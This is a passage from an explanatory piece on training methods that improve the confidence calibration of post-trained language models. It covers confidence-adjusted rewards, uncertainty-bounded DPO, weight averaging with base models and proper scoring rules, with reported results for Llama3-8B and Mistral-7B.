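Leng and colleagues changed the reward. One of their methods retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

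reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below. With this second method, Llama3-8B's ECE on a test of common sense was 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its ArenaHard score was lower (13.7 instead of 14.6), but Mistral-7B's was higher (11.4 instead of 10.5), so the method did not consistently reduce ArenaHard scores.

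The weakness of both methods is that they use voters' preferences to determine which answers deserve confidence. If voters liked a false answer, training would make the model confident in it.

Huang, Li and colleagues set a limit, based on the model's uncertainty, on how far DPO can push the chosen and rejected answers apart. In Mistral-7B, this removed up to 35.3% (850) of the confident mistakes seen with ordinary DPO and left results on reasoning tests unchanged. That implies about 1,560 remained, compared with 97 in the base model. Remedies applied after training, such as asking the model to check itself, removed at most 8%.

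Developers who have the base model can also average its weights with those of the post-trained model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found averaged models that were more accurate and better calibrated than the post-trained model, although they recovered only part of the calibration lost in post-training.

Newer methods train models directly with a proper scoring rule. In *CALIBER* (2026), models state a confidence and lose reward based on its squared distance from a target. The target can be whether the answer was right, or the share of several attempts that succeeded. If a model solves a problem in 7 of 10 attempts, it does best by stating 70%.

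This requires questions with checkable answers, and many arena prompts don't have one. No one has tested whether caution learned on facts and mathematics would carry over to ordinary conversation, or how many votes a model would lose there by being cautious.
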